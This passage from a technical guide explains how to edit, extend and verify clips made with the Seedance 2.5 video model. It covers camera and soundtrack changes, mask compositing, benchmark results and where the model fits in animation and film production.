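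ByteDance's plan fits about ten movements into 15 seconds, whereas Scenario recommends one main camera movement for each timed beat. Kittl, a design platform, gave Seedance 2.5 its highest mark, 4.67 out of 5, for camera control. But Kittl was testing newly generated clips, and it found that the model reinterpreted explicit shot lists instead of following them. In a camera edit, the model must follow the shot list and also preserve the original performance, so Scenario's simpler plan is the better first attempt.

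In BytePlus's general editing template, the source video defines the composition and camera movement, so a prompt for a camera edit has to drop both instructions. In the harbour shot, the circling camera keeps Marit on the left of the frame and Ines on the right. If the camera stays at its starting position, the women have to cross the screen and change sides, so "keep the composition" would contradict the edit.

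A clearer version would be:

```
Edit @Video 1. Change only the camera.
Keep Marit, Ines, their paths along the wall, every action
and its timing, the light, the visual style and the sound.
For all 12 seconds, the camera stays at its first position,
over the water, facing the side of the wall.
Marit walks from left to right. Ines walks from right to left.
```

A white model could probably show a more complicated camera path better than words. EvoLink accepts reference videos in addition to the source, so a user could add a second video only for the camera path. BytePlus has no template for this combination.

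Some camera changes don't need a generator. A 4K frame is 3,840 pixels wide, so an editor can crop it to 1,920 and get a full-HD shot that appears twice as close. Gradually shifting or resizing the crop imitates a small pan or a zoom without altering the actors' faces.

Researchers have built models specifically for changing the camera movement in a clip. *ReCamMaster* (2025), developed partly at Kuaishou, takes a source video and a new camera path, given as numbers. Its developers trained it on game-engine scenes in which several virtual cameras filmed the same action simultaneously, so the model could learn what one movement looks like from two positions, which ordinary footage seldom shows. Seedance may have had similar training, but ByteDance hasn't said so.

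### Drawing the change on a frame

Runway lets the user draw on the source video in its Edit and Extend modes. The user selects Sketch, moves to a frame, draws on it and exports the drawing. Runway then adds the frame to the prompt as an image reference, such as "@Image 1", along with its time in the video.

This is useful when a written description would be clumsy. The harbour wall has four similar iron bollards, and circling one is clearer than writing "the second bollard from the Lighthouse on the seaward side". A line can also show where a new rope should hang.

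The drawing marks the bollard at only one moment, and Seedance has to follow it as the camera moves, whereas a mask would mark the editable pixels in every frame. The prompt should still name the object, describe the change and include an instruction to keep the drawn line out of the video. If the edit has other references, their image numbers are also worth checking afterwards.

### Editing the soundtrack

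BytePlus says users can edit dialogue, language, voices, music and sound effects separately. Users write the instruction as they would for a picture edit. BytePlus's example for a conversation removes only the music and keeps the dialogue, lip movements, background ambience, action sounds, picture and cutting rhythm.

To change only the sound of a clip, an editor can place the new soundtrack from Seedance under the original video, which leaves the actors' faces unchanged. For a picture edit, adding the original soundtrack to the new video is safer than prompting Seedance to keep the audio unchanged. In both cases, the editor has to check that sound and picture still line up.

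The edited picture and the soundtrack may not line up immediately. According to the International Telecommunication Union, viewers notice a mismatch when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. The possible difference of 300 milliseconds in an edited clip is well beyond both thresholds. If the whole difference falls at the start, the editor can slide the soundtrack into place, but a gradual drift would take more work to fix.

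#### Replacing a line

Runware gives "change only the dialogue between 0:04 and 0:07" as an example edit and says that "the visuals stay put." That can be true if the speaker is off screen, but if she is visible, her mouth has to change. If Marit's line in the lighthouse kitchen changes from "Hold it level" to "Keep it steady", her lower lip no longer touches her teeth for the "v", and her lips have to close for the "p".

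```
Edit @Video 1. Only from 5 to 7 seconds, replace Marit's line.
Dialogue language: British English.
Marit says quietly: {Keep it steady.}
Keep the sound of her voice from @Video 1.
Match only her mouth and jaw to the new words.
Keep her gaze, head position and hands, the other characters,
the wind, all other sounds and the camera unchanged.
```

Both lines have four syllables, so the new one should fit the old pause without rushing her. A much longer line would run past the range or change the performance.

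#### Changing the language or voice

Translation often causes that problem. BytePlus's example changes a presenter's speech to American English while preserving the content and speaking times. If Marit takes one second to say the four syllables of "Hold it level", a Spanish version such as "Mantenla derecha" has to fit six syllables into the same second. That is an ordinary speed for Spanish, but it is faster than the slow delivery the director approved.

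According to Runware's *Multilingual video with Seedance 2.5*, the model generates speech and lip movement together in more than ten languages. Runware has no separate language setting and advises naming an accent as well as a language. BytePlus suggests putting the language, regional variety and manner of speaking before the spoken line, particularly if Seedance reads English text aloud in Chinese.

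To change a character's voice but keep the words, the user can attach a recording and state that it defines only the sound of the voice. The prompt should name the character, since "change the voice" is ambiguous when more than one character speaks. The prompt should also specify that the other speakers' voices stay the same.

Kittl scored Seedance's sound at 4.6 out of 5 and praised its lip sync, but again tested only newly generated clips. Kittl's version accepts no audio or video references, so the test couldn't cover editing. ByteDance had listed audio distortion and complex editing effects among the weaknesses of Seedance 2.0, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. The lip sync result is encouraging for replacing a line of dialogue in an existing clip, but the new line's voice and room sound must also match the audio on either side.

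#### Brackets for speech, sound and text

The prompt can be ordinary prose, but brackets help Seedance distinguish words that a character speaks from words that describe a sound:

| Content | Brackets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Music | `( )` | `(A slow solo fiddle)` |
| Sound effect | `< >` | `<A foghorn sounds in the distance>` |
| Speech | `{ }` | `{Hold it level.}` |
| Subtitle | `【 】` | `【North Harbour】` |

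Morphic says the brackets help prevent Seedance from showing dialogue as a caption or reading a sound effect aloud. Runware still recommends adding "No subtitles", because the model sometimes captions speech without being asked to. Scenario puts both ambience and music in round brackets, whereas BytePlus uses round brackets only for music. Because the two differ, a plain sentence is clearer for describing wind or a room's background hum.

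#### Using an existing recording

An uploaded recording may not appear in the finished file. Magnific sells access to the model, and its *Seedance 2.5 Pro integration* documentation says the model composes a new soundtrack guided by the recording's rhythm and character. For example, a track at 120 beats a minute would lead to new music at that tempo. Scenario also says its output doesn't include the uploaded sound.

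Runware's suggested instruction to replace the background music with "@Audio1" is risky if the production needs that exact song, because Seedance may generate something similar instead. The dependable method is to remove the old music, then add the chosen recording in an editing program.

An animator can likewise use a voice actor's recording to guide the character's lips, turn off generated sound if the service allows it, and put the original recording under the finished picture. This preserves the actor's performance, and Seedance only has to match the mouth to it. Scenario also recommends this approach because its moderation system can block a finished video because of the generated soundtrack.

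### No separate dialogue, music and effects tracks

Film and television productions normally keep dialogue, music and effects on separate tracks, often called stems. A distributor can then replace English dialogue with German without losing the footsteps and score. None of the documented Seedance interfaces examined here, including Cloudflare's, offers a way to export stems or mattes.

Magnific can switch off all sound or suppress only the music, but these settings change what the model generates and don't provide separate audio files. EvoLink's MOV option stores uncompressed PCM audio, which avoids further loss of sound quality but doesn't separate sounds such as footsteps and speech.

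Subtracting a version without music from the original wouldn't recover the music cleanly. If the original soundtrack is

*s* = *d* + *m* + *e*

for dialogue, music and effects, the edited version contains newly generated dialogue and effects, *d*′ and *e*′. The difference is

*s* − (*d*′ + *e*′) = *m* + (*d* − *d*′) + (*e* − *e*′)

Subtraction leaves only the music if the dialogue and effects match exactly. A shift of just half a millisecond inverts a 1,000-hertz tone, so subtraction doubles the tone instead of removing it.

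Source-separation software can estimate the stems from a finished mix, but some sound leaks between them. A production that plans ahead can get cleaner stems by asking Seedance for no music, recording important dialogue separately and adding its own effects. The sound editor can still use generated footsteps as a timing guide.

### Locked settings and the limits of "unchanged"

An edit takes its shape and length from the source, so the length setting on Scenario must stay on Auto. Runware's current interface immediately rejects a fixed number of seconds if the user has selected an edit. If only the prompt indicates an edit, Runware accepts the request with a fixed length, but the generation fails.

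Morphic requires a source clip of 4 to 30 seconds, so a two-second shot needs extra footage on either side, which the editor can trim off after the edit. EvoLink also offers draft mode for edits, but its drafts expire after 24 hours by default, compared with seven days on Scenario.

BytePlus allows for a difference in length of about 0.3 seconds, so the 288-frame harbour shot could have about 281 to 295 frames after editing. Morphic puts the difference at 0.4 seconds, or nine to ten frames. BytePlus attributes the difference to processing of the input frames and says the order of events should remain largely unchanged.

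Video compression may account for part of the change in frame count. Seedance 1.0's encoder turned 121 frames into 31 positions, one for the first frame and one for every four after it. If Seedance 2.5 uses the same arrangement, a 288-frame clip doesn't fit and has to become 285 or 289 frames long. That would explain a change of up to three frames, but not seven.

According to BytePlus, careful prompting makes important events more likely to align with the original clip, but it can't guarantee a frame-by-frame match. This is a problem for an editor who wants to return to the original halfway through a movement.

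The hosts describe their results more confidently. In the August version of its editing guide, Runware says the storm is "identical either side of the window" containing the lightning, and the bakery is "untouched" after the scooter disappears. Runware omits both statements from the later version but keeps the claim about every pixel of the café performance. Morphic says an edit leaves the rest of the frame alone, but acknowledges further down that frame-by-frame overlap isn't guaranteed.

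These statements may describe what a viewer notices, but none of the hosts gives a measurement showing that the pixels stayed the same. For production, it is safer to assume that BytePlus's limit applies.

Editing a clip repeatedly is also risky, because any damage from the first edit carries into the second. Runware recommends MOV files if one edit will feed another. This limits losses from saving the file, but Seedance still regenerates the picture each time. If two changes affect different areas, a compositor may get a better result by making each change separately from the original clip and combining the results.

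### How mask-based editing protects the rest

Published editing models often let the user mark exactly where a change may happen. *VACE* (2025), by Jiang, Han, Mao and colleagues at Alibaba, combines many video tasks in one model that takes text, a sequence of frames *F* and a matching sequence of masks *M* as input. In each mask, 1 marks a pixel to generate or change and 0 marks a pixel to keep.

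The software first separates the frames into two parts:

*F*change = *F* × *M*

*F*keep = *F* × (1 − *M*)

For the harbour shot, the first part would contain the boat and the second would contain everything around it. *VACE* encodes both parts and sends them, with the mask, through an added branch like the ones that carry depth maps in other systems. The main video model can then generate a patch of sea that fits its surroundings.

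The same inputs can be used for other tasks. If the mask is 1 everywhere and the frames are blank, the model generates a new video from text. If the mask is 0 for existing frames and 1 for blank frames after them, the model extends the clip. A mask that is 1 only inside the boat and only for four seconds limits the edit in both space and time. With Seedance, the user has to state both limits in the prompt.

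Even *VACE* doesn't guarantee that the kept pixels come back exactly, because it decodes the whole frame after generation. A compositor can guarantee it by applying the compositing equation from keying, with the mask as the opacity:

*Y* = *M* × *G* + (1 − *M*) × *F*

*G* is the generated frame and *Y* is the final frame. Suppose a stone in the wall has a brightness of 0.42 in the source and 0.44 in the generated frame. If *M* is 0 there, the stone's final brightness is 0.42, the same as in the source. If the stone is on a soft edge where *M* is 0.5, its final brightness is 0.43, which helps hide the join.

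This can work with Seedance too, if the edited clip lines up with the original. An artist would draw a loose mask around the missing boat and take only that patch from Seedance's result. The women, lantern and lighthouse would then come from the original. The method is easiest when the camera is still and the change is far from the actors. If Marit walks in front of the boat, the mask has to follow her outline.

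Alibaba later applied the *VACE* design to a newer video model in *Wan2.2-VACE-Fun* (2025). Other systems focus on removing objects. *MiniMax-Remover* (2025) reduces the number of generation steps to about six, while *ROSE* (2025) is designed to also remove an object's visible effects on the rest of the scene. It was trained on pairs of computer-generated videos, with and without an object, that covered shadows, reflections, cast light, translucent objects and mirrors.

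*ROSE* addresses a weakness of masks. A tight mask around the boat would leave its reflection unchanged, along with the rest of the water. Masks also help little when a change to sunset affects the whole frame, or when a moved camera changes where every object appears. They offer the most control over local edits, where an unwanted change to an actor's face is also least excusable.

### Extending a clip that is too short

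The prompt for an extension has to specify whether the new footage comes before or after the source. For footage that comes after, BytePlus recommends first describing the source's last frame, including the subjects' poses, positions and direction of movement, and then describing the new action.

The harbour shot has a convenient ending because its camera stops two seconds before the clip does:

```
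Extend @Video 1 forward.
The first new frame continues directly from its last frame:
Marit is on the left, walking left with the Lantern.
Ines is on the right, walking right. The camera is still.
Keep the Harbour Wall, dusk light, wind and framing unchanged.
Both women leave the frame. The empty wall remains in view.
```

If the edit needs only two more seconds, the user can generate four and trim the rest. Four seconds is the shortest length Runway and Scenario offer. Both sound and picture need checking at the join, since BytePlus says the new part may have a slightly different volume. The frames on either side of the join should look continuous but may not match pixel for pixel.

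Footage added before a source clip has to end at the clip's first frame. BytePlus tells users to describe that frame and exclude anything that should appear only later. For example, if Marit picks up the lantern in the source clip, the new footage must end with the lantern still on the ground. Seedance can also generate a bridge between two clips. The prompt for a bridge describes the end of the first clip, the start of the second and the movement that connects them.

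ByteDance Seed says repeated extensions can produce videos several minutes long. In its example, a 30-second extension of a scene in a subway carriage shows a boy running out with a football and a man chasing him into the street. If a shot is only two seconds too short, it is much safer to request a still camera and one simple action.

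## Checking whether the result followed the instructions

A missing bollard is easy to overlook in a new clip, because the clip has motion and sound and the reviewer usually hopes it is finished. Writing the checks down before watching helps. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProxyGenBench*, which compares how well five video models follow white models. Their 32 criteria cover whether a clip keeps the white model's structure, turns its rough parts into finished ones, and applies each reference to the right person or event. A language model then turned the criteria into specific questions for each test case. In a bakery scene, for example, one question is whether a wrapped parcel stays closed and in place through all three shots.

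Every question had to be based on the video model's inputs, and a production can reasonably apply the same rule. If nobody specified the colour of Ines's shoes, the wrong colour is a reason to rewrite the prompt and doesn't mean the control failed.

### Counting and overlaying

The harbour shot should contain one Marit, one Ines, one lantern, one lighthouse, four bollards and no boats. The best frames to count in are the first, the last, those on either side of a cut, and any where a person or object reappears after being hidden. The circling camera may take some bollards out of view, so the number in each frame should match the number of posts visible in the white model at that moment.

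To check positions, an editor can put the white model on a track above the finished clip, set it to half opacity, and compare the fixed objects first. If the cone and posts line up with the lighthouse and bollards but Marit stands to one side of her cylinder, her path is wrong. If the fixed objects are out of place too, the problem is more likely to be the camera.

A result can also follow its reference too closely. If Marit glides as stiffly as the cylinder that stood in for her, the shot is unusable even though she is in the right place.

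For an edit, the editor overlays the source video instead and switches to the software's difference mode, which subtracts one picture from the other. Identical areas turn black. A thin bright outline around a bollard means it has shifted slightly, while an even grey patch means its brightness has changed. Because an edited clip can differ from its source by about 0.3 seconds, the editor must line up the frames before comparing them.

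### One camera check in numbers

The overlay shows a miss in pixels, and some simple geometry turns it into metres. A point *X* metres to the side of the camera's axis and *Z* metres in front of the camera should fall

*x* = (*f* / *w*) × *N* × *X* / *Z*

pixels from the centre of the frame, where *f* is the focal length, *w* is the sensor width and *N* is the frame width in pixels. Take a 35 mm lens, a 36 mm sensor and a 1,920-pixel frame. A door handle 1 metre to the right and 5 metres away should fall (35 / 36) × 1,920 × 1 / 5, or about 373 pixels, right of centre. In a 1,280-pixel frame, the figure would be 249.

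Suppose the handle in the generated clip is only 340 pixels from the centre. The miss is 33 pixels, or 9 centimetres at that depth, but this one point can't show whether the handle or the camera is wrong. A second point can. A post 1 metre to the left and 10 metres away should be 187 pixels left of centre, and each possible cause of the first miss would put it somewhere different:

| What would put the handle at 340 pixels | Where the post would be |
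|---|---|
| The handle is 9 cm too far left | 187 pixels left, as planned |
| The camera is 49 cm too far back | 178 pixels left |
| The lens is 31.9 mm | 170 pixels left |
| The camera is 9 cm too far right | 203 pixels left |
| The camera points 1 degree too far right | 219 pixels left |

Some of these differ by only eight pixels, so a reliable check needs several points at sharp corners. Seedance also has no lens, and its perspective may not match any single camera. If no row fits all the points, the model has probably changed the shape of the room.

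Timing needs checking before position, because a late camera looks misplaced even if its path is correct. In the harbour shot, the camera turns at 22.5 degrees a second with a 24 mm lens. If the output runs two frames late, the camera is 1.9 degrees behind, and a distant landmark appears about 42 pixels from where it should be in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame.

Whether a 33-pixel miss matters depends on how the shot will be used. If the clip goes straight into an edit, a constant miss of that size is harmless, and the editor can reframe the shot. If the miss grows from zero to 33 pixels over two seconds, anything a compositor adds using the planned camera will slide across the door. In compositing, even a drift of two or three pixels would be worth fixing.

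### Measuring what should have stayed the same

Researchers usually put a number on unchanged areas. *Object-Aware Background-Controlled Editing via Weighted Velocity Guidance* (2026) reports four measures, all calculated outside a mask of the edited object. One is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between pixels. Another is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the same error in decibels:

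PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE)

with brightness running from 0 to 1. Higher is better. The other two, SSIM and LPIPS, compare local patterns and the features that a trained network detects, so they come closer to what a viewer would notice.

The PSNR is 34 decibels if every pixel in a frame brightens from 0.42 to 0.44, and also if only a face covering 1% of the frame changes, by a very visible 0.2. An average over the whole background can therefore miss a ruined face, so each face needs its own measurement.

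Judging by published scores, researchers use the word "preserved" loosely. *Edit-VAR* (2026), an editing system that needs no extra training, scored best on preservation among the comparable methods in its test, but its PSNR of 22.58 corresponds to a typical error of about 19 brightness levels out of 255 in the areas meant to stay unchanged. Some of that error may come from shifts too small for a viewer to see.

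An edit with several instructions needs a separate check for each. *CoinVE-200K* (2026) covers such edits and measures, among other things, whether a change is correct, stays within its intended area and lasts. The researchers' own model beat Seedance 2.0 and Kling O3 on all three measures. They didn't test Seedance 2.5, but the same checks apply to it. For example, a lantern may turn copper as requested, but the colour may also spread to Marit's sleeve, and the lantern may turn back to brass at second 9.

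### Checking faces and sound

To check a face across cuts, the reviewer can export a still from each shot and line the stills up beside the reference image, choosing similar angles where possible. Comparing only neighbouring shots can miss gradual changes, because Marit's nose could change a little at each of five cuts without any single cut looking wrong.

Faces and clothes need separate checks, because Tang and colleagues found videos in which two characters had swapped faces but kept the right outfits. A reviewer who recognises Marit by her yellow oilskin would miss the swap. Across the five models, the score for matching a face to its reference was 0.897 out of 1, but the score for linking the right person and object to an action was only 0.636, so the reviewer should also check who lights the lantern and who receives it.

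Sound needs closer checking than faces. In the same tests, matching a voice or other sound to its source scored 0.768, while timing sound to the picture scored 0.513, so a character may well speak in the right voice at the wrong moment.

The simplest timing check uses sounds with a visible cause, such as the "p" in "Keep it steady" or the clink of a lantern touching the table. An editor can step to the frame that shows the cause and compare its timing with the sound's waveform. At 24 frames a second, viewers may notice sound that is a little over one frame early or three frames late. Checking near both the beginning and the end shows whether the delay grows.

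The final render needs the same checks as the test version. In August, 曹芸, whose animation company in Hangzhou has been trying to make a feature for cinemas, told 市象 that the same prompt could give noticeably different results when the team moved from 480p or 720p to 1080p or 4K. The draft mode that ByteDance added in October may help, but the larger version still needs checking even when the draft is good.

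### AIX财经's six tasks

On 2 August, two days after the launch, AIX财经 published a test of six tasks on Jimeng. Most tasks needed only one or two generations to produce a result the testers considered good enough.

The first was a 30-second farewell at a railway station. The person saying goodbye had to show restrained sadness, mostly through the eyes and mouth. The skin looked less waxy than in Seedance 2.0, and the face, lighting and mood stayed consistent throughout. The second was a duel in Northern Song China between a swordsman in red and a fighter in black. Their faces, clothes and weapons stayed the same across cuts, and the fight flowed without obvious freezes.

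The testers then extended the duel by 10 seconds. The original ended with the two men back to back, several steps apart, and the extension left them standing there too long. When they started fighting again, the fight felt like a new scene attached to the old one. The costumes and visual style matched, but the story lost its pace.

The white-model task was to turn a city of plain blocks and road outlines into a ruined city of the future. Seedance kept the buildings largely in place, with no obvious errors in perspective, and added worn surfaces and a gloomy atmosphere. This is good evidence that a white model can control the layout of a set.

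The fifth task was to make a drinks advert from 30 images, 30 seconds of video and an audio track. Seedance copied the illustrated style and followed the reference footage fairly well, but it showed people picking lemons and the finished product was orange juice. Each part might pass a quick look on its own, so a reviewer would need to compare the fruit with the juice to catch the mistake. A prop check therefore has to cover what each prop is as well as how many there are.

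In the last task, Seedance turned a picture of an industrial robot arm into a video of the arm gripping objects. The movement was broadly right, though the video looked more like an advert than factory footage. It also opened with an unrequested close-up of a pen. When the testers asked Seedance to change the pen to a phone, it did, and they saw no changes in the other shots, though they didn't report a pixel comparison.

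Jimeng's moderation rejected the first prompts for both the farewell and the duel, and similar rejections followed in later scenes. The farewell contained nothing obviously sensitive. The testers had to cut and reword their prompts. They found that longer, more detailed prompts were slower and more likely to fail, which is a problem because the model's controls depend on detailed prompts.

One team ran these tests on one service and judged the results by eye. It didn't try green-screen replacement, a white model with characters, or a change of camera path. The biggest limitation is the small number of runs. A control that works only half the time could easily pass a single trial, and even ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate of about 75%.

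The duel should therefore not outweigh ByteDance Seed's own admission that the model is weak at complex motion and interactions between subjects, because a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness on launch day.

### Other hands-on tests

A day earlier, 虎嗅's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) compared Seedance with H3, a rival from the Chinese company MiniMax that launched on the same day. In the hardest film task, a fox runs through a museum at night and touches a waking dinosaur skeleton. The prompt for the 15-second video specified a continuous take with a dive through a whale skeleton, a low tracking shot, a whip pan, a 270-degree circle and a fast rise.

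H3 kept the museum stable and produced the more cinematic picture, but it left out the dive, followed the fox from behind instead of from the side, and never made it run properly. Seedance carried out nearly all the camera movements, but it cut between them despite the instruction to use a single take, and the shots didn't seem to belong to the same museum. The stone columns disappeared from the last view, and several skeletons had turned into animals with skin and flesh.

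A drinks advert gave a similar result. H3's lighting looked more expensive, while Seedance's video ended on the correct can. Neither model could make the dancer moonwalk, and in Seedance's version the dancer took a few small running steps instead.

Both models failed a robot task that required four camera views of the same action at once. H3 repeated one viewpoint four times. Seedance produced different viewpoints, but the robot and its movements had little to do with the prompt. This failure is notable because ByteDance Seed says the model can generate high-quality video for training robots. However, the testers used only text, and a white model might have helped. A filmmaker who wants two angles on the same action would face a similar problem.

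These comparisons are also limited because Seedance ran at 720p through an agent on another ByteDance service, whereas H3 ran through a different service with different output settings. The article doesn't give the number of attempts.

Sources disagree about whether Seedance 2.5 follows shot instructions better than its predecessor. 黄 and 樊 (2026), in *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕*, and 曹芸's team both found that it did. 黄 also wrote the museum test, so those two articles are not independent. In *Is Seedance 2.5 Actually Better Than 2.0?*, Kapwing prefers 2.5 for consistent characters and physical contact but 2.0 for precise shot instructions and stylised pictures. Kapwing is an online video editor, and its comparison also uses only a few examples.

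Few film or effects professionals seem to have published controlled tests under their own names. 曹芸's account comes closest because it describes months of production work on a semi-realistic 3D film. The team could get a good individual shot but struggled to match it with the dozens around it, so artists had to fill the gaps with manual modelling and repairs. The team eventually returned to Seedance 2.0, partly because they could predict what it would do. The farewell and museum tests could not have revealed the difficulty of matching shots, because each produced only one clip.

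### How often a white model's structure survives

The best evidence on white models comes from Tang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent. Tencent competes with ByteDance but had no model in the test. The team built 312 cases from 60 scenes, and 294 of the cases included a white model or similar guide video. Each video model normally got one attempt per case, at 720p.

Twelve of the criteria cover structure, including the number of subjects, their positions and paths, the camera and the order of events. The results below are for cases without separate audio references:

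| Model | Keeps structure | Completes rough parts | Matches references and instructions | Clips passing all 12 structural checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.774 | 0.566 | 0.693 | 14.0% |
| Kling 4.0 | 0.746 | 0.591 | 0.652 | 15.0% |
| Wan 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.557 | 0.642 | 16.4% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.698 | 0.505 | 0.642 | 17.4% |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.639 | 0.539 | 0.667 | 7.2% |

Seedance 2.5 has the best average for structure, equivalent to passing about nine of the twelve checks, but only about one clip in seven passes all twelve. For a shot that has to match a plan, the share of clips that pass every check matters more than the average, because getting the camera right doesn't make up for a missing character.

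The researchers also combine the results into one strict score:

*S* = *Q* × *ρ*²

*Q* is the average of the three main scores, and *ρ* is the share of structural checks that the clip passes. A clip with a *Q* of 0.8 that passes nine of the twelve checks would get 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.45. Seedance 2.5 leads on this score too, at 0.450, with Kling 4.0 at 0.425.

With separate audio references, the share of Seedance 2.5 clips that pass every structural check falls to 4%, or about two clips out of at most 60.

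Across 50 pairs of videos, one made with a white model and one without, the white model raised the accuracy of action changes from 0.894 to 1.000 and spatial consistency across shots from 0.833 to 0.952. A language model also compared each pair in both orders. It chose the video made with a white model both times in 35 pairs, and never chose the other video both times.

Replacing coarse shapes in the white model with detailed ones raised Seedance 2.5's score for structure from 0.780 to 0.801 but lowered its score for completing rough parts from 0.598 to 0.538. This supports BytePlus's advice to leave out limbs that nobody has animated. Longer prompts raised the strict score only slightly, from 0.434 to 0.458.

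The 12 cases built from unfinished production scenes are especially relevant to animation studios. In these cases, Seedance 2.5 scored 0.924 for structure but 0.318 for matching the other instructions and references to the right subjects and events. It could follow the studio's layout and still put the wrong costume on a character. MiniMax H3 had the highest matching score, but it was only 0.500.

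These figures come mainly from an automated judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.9% of the judgments they checked, and on 89.7% of those about structure. Each clip gets twelve checks, so a few errors could easily change whether the clip passes them all. The gap between 14.0% and 17.4% is therefore weak evidence that Seedance 2.0 is the more dependable model.

### Benchmarks for other kinds of instruction

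*OmniVBench* tests motion references with prompts that don't describe the movement, so the model has to get it from the video. A production can test a reference the same way. If the prompt also says that Marit limps, a limp in the result doesn't show that the model used the actor's recorded walk.

*Code2Video-Compass* (2026) compares Seedance 2.5 with 18 language models that make videos by writing computer code. On 60 tasks of up to 30 seconds, Seedance scored 0.795 for following instructions, against 0.946 for Claude Opus 5.5 and an average of 0.754 for all 18. Seedance beat Claude Opus 5.5 on three other measures. Code lets a programmer specify exact positions and times, which is an advantage for a moving diagram or a title sequence, but it is a much less obvious way to make a believable actor.

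### Why a preference score does not measure control

The best-known rankings ask people which of two videos they prefer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, voters see two videos with sound made from the same starting image, without knowing which models made them. The votes produce an Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess. In autumn 2026, the leading models were almost level:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
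|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 | 1,124 to 1,156 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 | 1,123 to 1,153 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | 1,121 to 1,155 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 | 1,115 to 1,149 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | 1,111 to 1,143 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 | 1,108 to 1,142 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | 1,103 to 1,139 |

Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads by *D* points should win a share of votes equal to

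1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Seedance 2.5 leads Seedance 2.0 by 17 points, which means it wins about 52% of their comparisons. The intervals of all seven models overlap, so their exact order means little.

More importantly, the voters choose the result they like. Someone comparing the two museum videos might reasonably vote for H3 because it looks more like a film, but a director who needed the dive through the whale skeleton would have to reject it. A vote also only compares the two videos, so one still wins even if both put the lighthouse in the wrong place. And because each test starts from a single image, the ranking doesn't cover white models, several references or green screens.

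MiniMax H3 has the highest score in this preference ranking, but it came last of five for keeping a white model's structure. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different cases and possibly different settings. The structural result is more relevant to a studio choosing a model for planned shots.

Editing rankings are slightly better evidence of whether a model followed instructions, because voters can see whether the requested change happened. According to Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena*, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 led Artificial Analysis' editing ranking in August with 1,189 points from 5,225 votes. But a voter watching two short clips is unlikely to notice that a bollard has moved ten pixels or that a badge has lost a letter.

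The version in a ranking may also differ from the one on sale. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led three of Artificial Analysis' four video categories in the spring, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. An unnamed industry source told 黄 and 樊 that the ranked version used far more generation steps than the one available to customers, giving 1,024 steps versus 32 as an illustration. Their article offers no documents to support this. A buyer can avoid the problem by running a few of the production's own shots several times each on the service it intends to use, and recording how many results pass every check.

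## Using the controls in animation and film production

Once a shot passes its checks, it usually goes to someone else for more work. A layout artist gives a 3D scene to an animator, the animator gives moving characters to a lighting artist, and a compositor gives finished pictures to a colourist. Seedance 2.5 produces only a flat video with sound, so it fits most easily where the next person doesn't need anything else.

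| Stage | Useful controls | What the next department needs | Does Seedance supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | References, storyboard grid | A clip that conveys the idea | Yes |
| Previsualization | White model | Timing, camera positions, lenses | Timing only |
| Layout | White model | A 3D scene with its camera and exact length | No |
| Animation | White model, keyframes, motion references | Movement that others can still adjust | No, only finished frames |
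| Effects | Green screen, object edits | Separate layers with mattes | No |
| Finishing | Small edits, extensions | Exact length, known colour, full resolution, separate sound tracks | Partly |

### Pitch and previsualization

A director pitching the lighthouse film needs a minute or so of footage that feels like the film. They can use reference images for the character designs and a storyboard grid to set out the shots. It hardly matters if Marit's plait changes length between shots, because nobody will use the files in later production. The cheaper Flash version is often good enough for a pitch. Scenario charges 304 credits for 10 seconds of Flash at 720p, compared with 464 for the full model.

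Before showing the pitch clip to a broadcaster, a studio that plans to make the film in conventional 3D should check that its artists can reproduce the clip's brushwork and lighting, because the broadcaster will expect the film to look like the clip.

Previsualization for live action also has to show how a shot can be filmed. In the harbour shot, the camera travels halfway round a circle with a radius of 8 metres in eight seconds, which is about 25 metres at 3.1 metres a second. Most of the arc is over water, so a crew would probably need a drone, since rails would require a platform in the harbour. The 3D scene behind the white model contains these numbers, but the finished Seedance clip doesn't. The director can use the clip to decide whether the shot is worth the trouble, but the crew would need the scene file to plan how to film it.

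A clip generated from text alone has no scene file, so someone has to rebuild the shot in 3D to find out whether a real camera could make the move. An animated film isn't limited to moves a real camera could make, and its white model can go straight to the layout department.

Dreamina sensibly recommends the Blender workflow to previsualization artists for testing camera moves, blocking and pacing. It also promises previews that "match final footage", which no tool can guarantee for live action because artists make previews before the crew films.

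### Layout and animation

In 3D animation, the layout department fixes the camera, the positions of the characters and the length of each shot. The animators then work in that scene. Giving Seedance 2.5 a white model is a quick way to see a layout with finished surfaces and light, but the layout itself stays in Blender or Maya.

Camera edits can cause confusion at this stage. Dreamina advertises that users can change the viewpoint of a generated video without rendering the scene again. If the director approves the new angle, the video no longer matches the camera in the Blender file, and a layout artist has to copy the new angle by eye. It is safer to use the edit to explore an idea, then move the Blender camera and render a new white model.

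Live-action effects teams use the terms "layout" or "matchmove" for a related job, recreating the filmed camera's movement in 3D so that added objects stay in place. They need the original footage and the lens details, which Seedance doesn't provide.

A coarse white model saves the most animation work because Seedance generates the acting, but nobody can adjust that acting afterwards. If the director wants Ines to touch her cap four frames later, an animator working in 3D software can move the gesture by a sixth of a second without changing anything else. Runway advises against relying on Seedance's timestamps for such precise timing, and a new take may also change her walk.

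A fine white model lets the animator control the gesture. To change it, the animator adjusts the model in 3D, renders the grey video again and sends it back to Seedance, which handles only the surfaces, lighting and final rendering. However, Seedance generates the surfaces anew on each run, so the creases in Marit's oilskin may differ from the version the director approved last week and from the shots before and after.

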